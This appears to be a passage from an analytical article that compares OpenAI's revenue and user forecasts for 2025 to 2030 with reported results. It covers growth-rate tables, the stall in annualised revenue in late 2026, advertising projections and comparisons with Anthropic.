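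A few days after Altman's remark, Zitron questioned it in *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew* and estimated revenue of about $8 billion by the end of September. That estimate holds up well, because it leaves $5.1 billion for the last quarter, or $1.7 billion a month, which fits a company that ended the year at $21.4 billion annualised. Zitron's doubt was justified, though the later calculation from Microsoft's payments was far too low.

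Altman also predicted that annualised revenue would be more than $20 billion by the end of the year, and it was. (According to the summary of Muppidi's story, OpenAI multiplied four weeks of revenue by 12 rather than 13. If so, the actual pace was about $23 billion.) The prediction deserves little credit, because revenue in the second half of 2025 averaged $17.5 billion a year and rose throughout, so OpenAI must have been close to $20 billion already by November.

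### A billion weekly users

OpenAI missed its best-known goal for 2025, which concerned users rather than revenue. The goal was for ChatGPT to have one billion weekly users by the end of the year. In February 2026 it had about 900 million, according to *OpenAI is 'strongly positioned,' says Wedbush's Dan Ives* (Estrada, 2026). The Decoder gives 910 million and calls this a new high, so the December number was probably lower and the outcome ratio no more than 0.91.

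The goal was an internal target, and OpenAI may have set it high to motivate staff. It was not absurd, since ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users in March 2025 to 800 million in October, a rate that would have brought it close to a billion by the end of December. Growth then slowed. The Decoder relays a report that attributes the slowdown to GPT-5, which OpenAI released that summer, and a later recovery to its "warmer" successors.

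OpenAI could meet its revenue forecast with fewer users than expected because so few of them paid. In early 2025, fewer than 5% of ChatGPT's weekly users had a subscription, and OpenAI did not plan to make money from the rest until 2026. Having a hundred million fewer free users than forecast therefore barely reduced its 2025 revenue, but its revenue forecasts for later years relied on making money from free users through advertising or shopping commissions.

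## Are the targets for 2026 to 2030 on course?

OpenAI will probably beat the 2026 revenue forecasts it made in 2025 and early 2026, and its older targets for 2028 to 2030 now require much slower growth than it has had so far. Its newest target looks harder to meet. In December 2026, OpenAI expected revenue to triple to about $105 billion in 2027, but its annualised revenue had not grown since September.

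### How the targets grew

In autumn 2024 OpenAI aimed for revenue of $100 billion in 2029, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*. By April 2025 it was telling current and potential investors to expect $125 billion in 2029 and $174 billion in 2030, according to TipRanks. Later in 2025 it moved the $100 billion target to an earlier date. The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws* gives that date as "2028 or 2029" but says the growth would take about three years from 2025, which suggests 2028. In November 2025 Altman suggested on a podcast that OpenAI could reach $100 billion in 2027, The Daily Upside reported.

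Altman's forecast was well above those in the company's own documents. Three months later, OpenAI forecast $62 billion for 2027, according to The Decoder. Its forecast for 2030 was more ambitious, at more than $280 billion, as Ghaffary reported in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (2026). The forecast of $105 billion for 2027 appeared in December 2026. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, cites The Information for this forecast and adds that, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI gave investors the same figure.

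The table shows how fast revenue would have to grow each year to reach each target, starting from either the $13.07 billion booked in 2025 or the $35 billion OpenAI expects for 2026.

| Reported | Target | Yearly growth needed from 2025 | Yearly growth needed from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | $100 billion in 2029 | 66% | 42% |
| April 2025 | $125 billion in 2029 | 76% | 53% |
| April 2025 | $174 billion in 2030 | 68% | 49% |
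| Later in 2025 | $100 billion in 2028 | 97% | 69% |
| November 2025 | $100 billion in 2027 | 177% | 186% |
| February 2026 | more than $280 billion in 2030 | 85% | 68% |
| December 2026 | about $105 billion in 2027 | 183% | 200% |

If OpenAI's revenue reaches $35 billion in 2026, it will have grown 168% in a year. That is faster than any of the targets for 2028 or later required, so those targets would become easier to reach, while the two for 2027 would become harder. The 2027 targets also go against the trend. Revenue grew about fourfold in 2024 and 3.5-fold in 2025, and is forecast to grow 2.7-fold in 2026, so tripling in 2027 would mean that growth sped up after slowing for three years in a row.

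OpenAI raised its forecasts most for the most distant years. Between April 2025 and February 2026, it raised its forecast for 2026 by 3% (from $29 billion to $30 billion), for 2027 by 15% and for 2030 by at least 60%. Compounding explains some of this, because a slightly higher growth rate makes a large difference after five years. But OpenAI also raised the growth rate it expected after 2027 from 48% to 65% a year. Its 2025 revenue was only 3% above forecast, which does little to justify that increase.

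OpenAI also kept changing which products it expected the revenue to come from. In autumn 2024 it thought that new offerings such as video generation and robotics software might outsell its API by late 2025. In April 2025 it expected agents and other new products to overtake ChatGPT by the end of the decade. Within months it had cut its API forecast by $5 billion over five years and its agent forecast by $26 billion, according to EMARKETER, and by 2026 the largest new source of revenue was advertising. ChatGPT was selling better than expected, so OpenAI had some reason to raise the total. But the total kept rising while the reasons for it changed, so it is hard to treat as a prediction about particular products.

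### Revenue in 2026

OpenAI began 2026 slowly by its own standards. Revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports*, and rose 18% to $6.7 billion in the second. Anthropic overtook OpenAI on quarterly revenue for the first time. OpenAI's revenue then rose almost 50% to $10 billion in the third quarter, as Dina reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) credits new models, "aggressive price cuts" and a greater focus on agents.

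Most of the jump came from businesses. Friar told investors that enterprise revenue had doubled from the previous quarter, that consumer revenue had grown 20%, and that each now made up half of the total, according to a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report (杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*). These percentages fit the quarterly totals and imply that enterprise revenue rose from about $2.5 billion to $4.9 billion and consumer revenue from about $4.2 billion to $5.1 billion. Businesses therefore seem to have paid OpenAI more in those three months than in all of 2025.

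Friar also said that ChatGPT had passed 100 million subscribers and that OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users. About one user in twelve was paying, compared with fewer than one in twenty in early 2025. Consumer revenue of $5.1 billion a quarter works out at $17 a month for each of 100 million subscribers, or a little more if many of them joined late in the quarter. Some of that revenue may have come from advertising. As in 2025, consumer revenue was growing because OpenAI was adding subscribers rather than raising prices.

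### Two months without growth

OpenAI expected growth to continue after September. Rao (2026), in *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*, described the company's message to investors in early October, and Bloomberg reported a target of $70 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year. (This is separate from the disputed claim that OpenAI had already reached nearly $70 billion in September.)

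OpenAI's annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below internal expectations. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays these figures from a Wall Street Journal report that cited anonymous sources. The figures imply that OpenAI had expected about $62.5 billion by then. Growing at a constant monthly rate from $50 billion at the end of September to the year-end target of $70 billion would have put revenue at $62.6 billion at the end of November, so the internal expectations and the target look like the same forecast. To reach the target, revenue would have to grow 40% in December.

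The Journal's sources partly blame the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model. Customers had not increased their spending on OpenAI's products, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Forlini also points to competition from Google's new Neon model and from Anthropic, which is especially strong among business customers.

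OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business". It told Fortune that advertising was "scaling rapidly", that cybersecurity products were another major focus, and that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter. These statements are consistent with the Journal's figures, because the third quarter ended just before the two flat months began.

OpenAI can still meet its full-year forecast of $35 billion. It had booked $22.4 billion by the end of September. At an annual pace of $50 billion, it would book another $12.5 billion in the last quarter without growing, bringing the year's total to $34.9 billion. If annualised revenue had risen steadily to $70 billion, the total would have been about $37 billion. Since revenue could nearly match the forecast without any growth in the last quarter, a near-perfect result for 2026 would not show that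 OpenAI had predicted the autumn correctly.

This calculation assumes that OpenAI's run rate tracks the revenue it books. Landymore describes the run rate as subscription revenue plus projected customer usage, which is a looser definition than the four-week method The Information reported. But the run rate roughly matched booked revenue in the third quarter. A run rate rising steadily from $29 billion to $50 billion would bring in about $9.7 billion over three months, and OpenAI booked $10 billion.

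### What would $105 billion in 2027 take?

The two flat months matter much more for 2027, because OpenAI will start the year from a lower level than it planned. Suppose the annual pace is still $50 billion at the end of December and revenue then grows by the same percentage every month:

| Monthly growth in 2027 | Revenue in 2027 | Outcome ratio against $105 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50 billion | 0.48 |
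| 3% | $61 billion | 0.58 |
| 5% | $70 billion | 0.66 |
| 8% | $85 billion | 0.81 |
| 11% | $105 billion | 1.00 |

If OpenAI had reached its target of $70 billion by December, it would have needed to grow by about 6% a month. It fell $20 billion short, so it needs to grow nearly twice as fast.

OpenAI's annualised revenue grew by an average of 8% a month from the end of 2025 to the end of November 2026, but unevenly. It rose about 5% a month in the first half of 2026, 19% a month in the third quarter and not at all in October and November. A single popular model or product seems able to change OpenAI's revenue substantially within a few months, which is a reason not to extrapolate from either the third quarter or the two months after it.

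Part of Friar's case for 2027 is that selling through several cloud companies will give OpenAI a strong push. She said that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft Azure had held it back, and that Anthropic's success had shown her the value of selling more widely. She may be right, because some of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who already buy everything else through their cloud provider, and OpenAI is only beginning to reach them. However, these sales will add less to OpenAI's reported revenue if it counts them net.

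OpenAI also has a reason to make 2027 look good, because it has been struggling to close a $20 billion funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has given investors more time. Its other forecasts for 2026 have also proved inaccurate. It now expects to burn $45 billion in cash during the year, about 80% more than it had forecast.

### A hundred billion dollars from advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. It then told investors to expect ad revenue of $2.5 billion that year, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030*. The Information gave almost the same numbers, with $2.4 billion for 2026 and $102 billion for 2030.

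If advertising brings in $100 billion in 2030, it would supply more than a third of OpenAI's revenue that year. The February forecasts for 2030 are $150 billion from consumers, $70 billion from ChatGPT for businesses, $47.5 billion from the API and $15 billion from hardware and other new products. These add up to $282.5 billion, which leaves no room for another $100 billion, so the advertising revenue must be mostly or entirely in the consumer figure. If so, subscriptions would bring in only about $50 billion in 2030, the amount OpenAI had once expected from them in 2029.

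Even the first year's target was steep. The pilot reached $100 million in annualised revenue, or about $8 million a month, in under two months. If that was the pace at the end of March, sales would have had to grow by around 70% every month until December to total $2.5 billion for the year. "Scaling rapidly" is too vague to show whether sales grew that fast.

OpenAI's 2030 target assumes that 2.75 billion people will use its products every week. In April 2025 the company had assumed 2 billion, and it raised the number shortly after missing its goal of one billion for the end of 2025. The higher figure is now fairly plausible, since OpenAI had 1.2 billion users in autumn 2026 and would reach it by the end of 2030 by growing a little over 20% a year.

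Earning enough from each user is the harder part. $100 billion from 2.75 billion users is $36 per user per year, while $2.5 billion from today's users is about $2. According to Axios, chatbot advertising could be unusually lucrative because people tell a chatbot directly what they are trying to do, whereas Google and Meta have to infer much of it. But ads could also make users doubt that the chatbot is working for them, and Anthropic has promoted its chatbot, Claude, as ad-free. OpenAI's experience of selling subscriptions doesn't help much here, because the customers are advertisers, who can compare their results with those from Google, Meta, Amazon and TikTok.

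### Has any company grown this fast?

Epoch AI found seven American companies in the past fifty years that grew from $10 billion to $100 billion in yearly sales within a decade, The Decoder reports. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each, and Google took ten. Other companies that reached $10 billion quickly, such as the vaccine maker Moderna and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy, have never passed $40 billion.

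OpenAI's revenue passed $10 billion in 2025. To meet its 2027 target, it would have to reach $105 billion within two years. Even its first and most modest target, $100 billion in 2029, would require it to get there within four. On this evidence, OpenAI is unlikely to meet any of its targets, including those it is currently ahead of.

Anthropic's results make the historical comparison less convincing. It booked about $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including about $17 billion in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, its annual revenue will have grown from under $5 billion to about $50 billion in one year. Counting partner sales gross raises Anthropic's total, but too little to affect this conclusion. A search of the past fifty years would also have made this growth look impossible, so businesses' demand for AI may not resemble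 demand for cars or online advertising.

But Anthropic's growth has also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. A company that has reached $50 billion quickly still has to double to reach $100 billion.

### Guesses or underestimates?

OpenAI's revenue has more than doubled each year so far, but critics have called its long-range targets absurd from the start. Battelle (2025), in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*, called the April 2025 forecast for 2029 "fantasy" because it required revenue to double every year for five years. If OpenAI books $35 billion in 2026, its revenue will have grown more than ninefold in two years, compared with the fourfold growth that doubling each year would produce. Revenue would then need to grow 54% a year to reach the $129 billion that Battelle cites for 2029.

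Martin Peers of The Information made a different objection in 2026. He advised OpenAI to stop giving investors long-range forecasts, since he believed nobody could take a revenue figure for 2030 seriously. He thought the analyst Jim Chanos had spoken for others in suggesting that the projections were maybe "just guesses". OpenAI's earlier forecasts proved too low, but that doesn't really answer the objection, because the forecast for 2023 was too low by a factor of four or five, and one would expect errors that large, in either direction, from guesses.

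OpenAI's past underestimates are evidence against the claim that it habitually exaggerates, at least in forecasts one or two years ahead. They are much weaker evidence about the February 2026 forecast for 2030, because that forecast is for almost five years ahead and the longest one that can be checked so far was for two.

OpenAI has made three very different forecasts of its 2027 revenue. If revenue doubles to $70 billion that year, it will be 30% above the April 2025 forecast of $54 billion, 13% above the February 2026 forecast of $62 billion, and a third below the December 2026 forecast, which OpenAI made with the most information.
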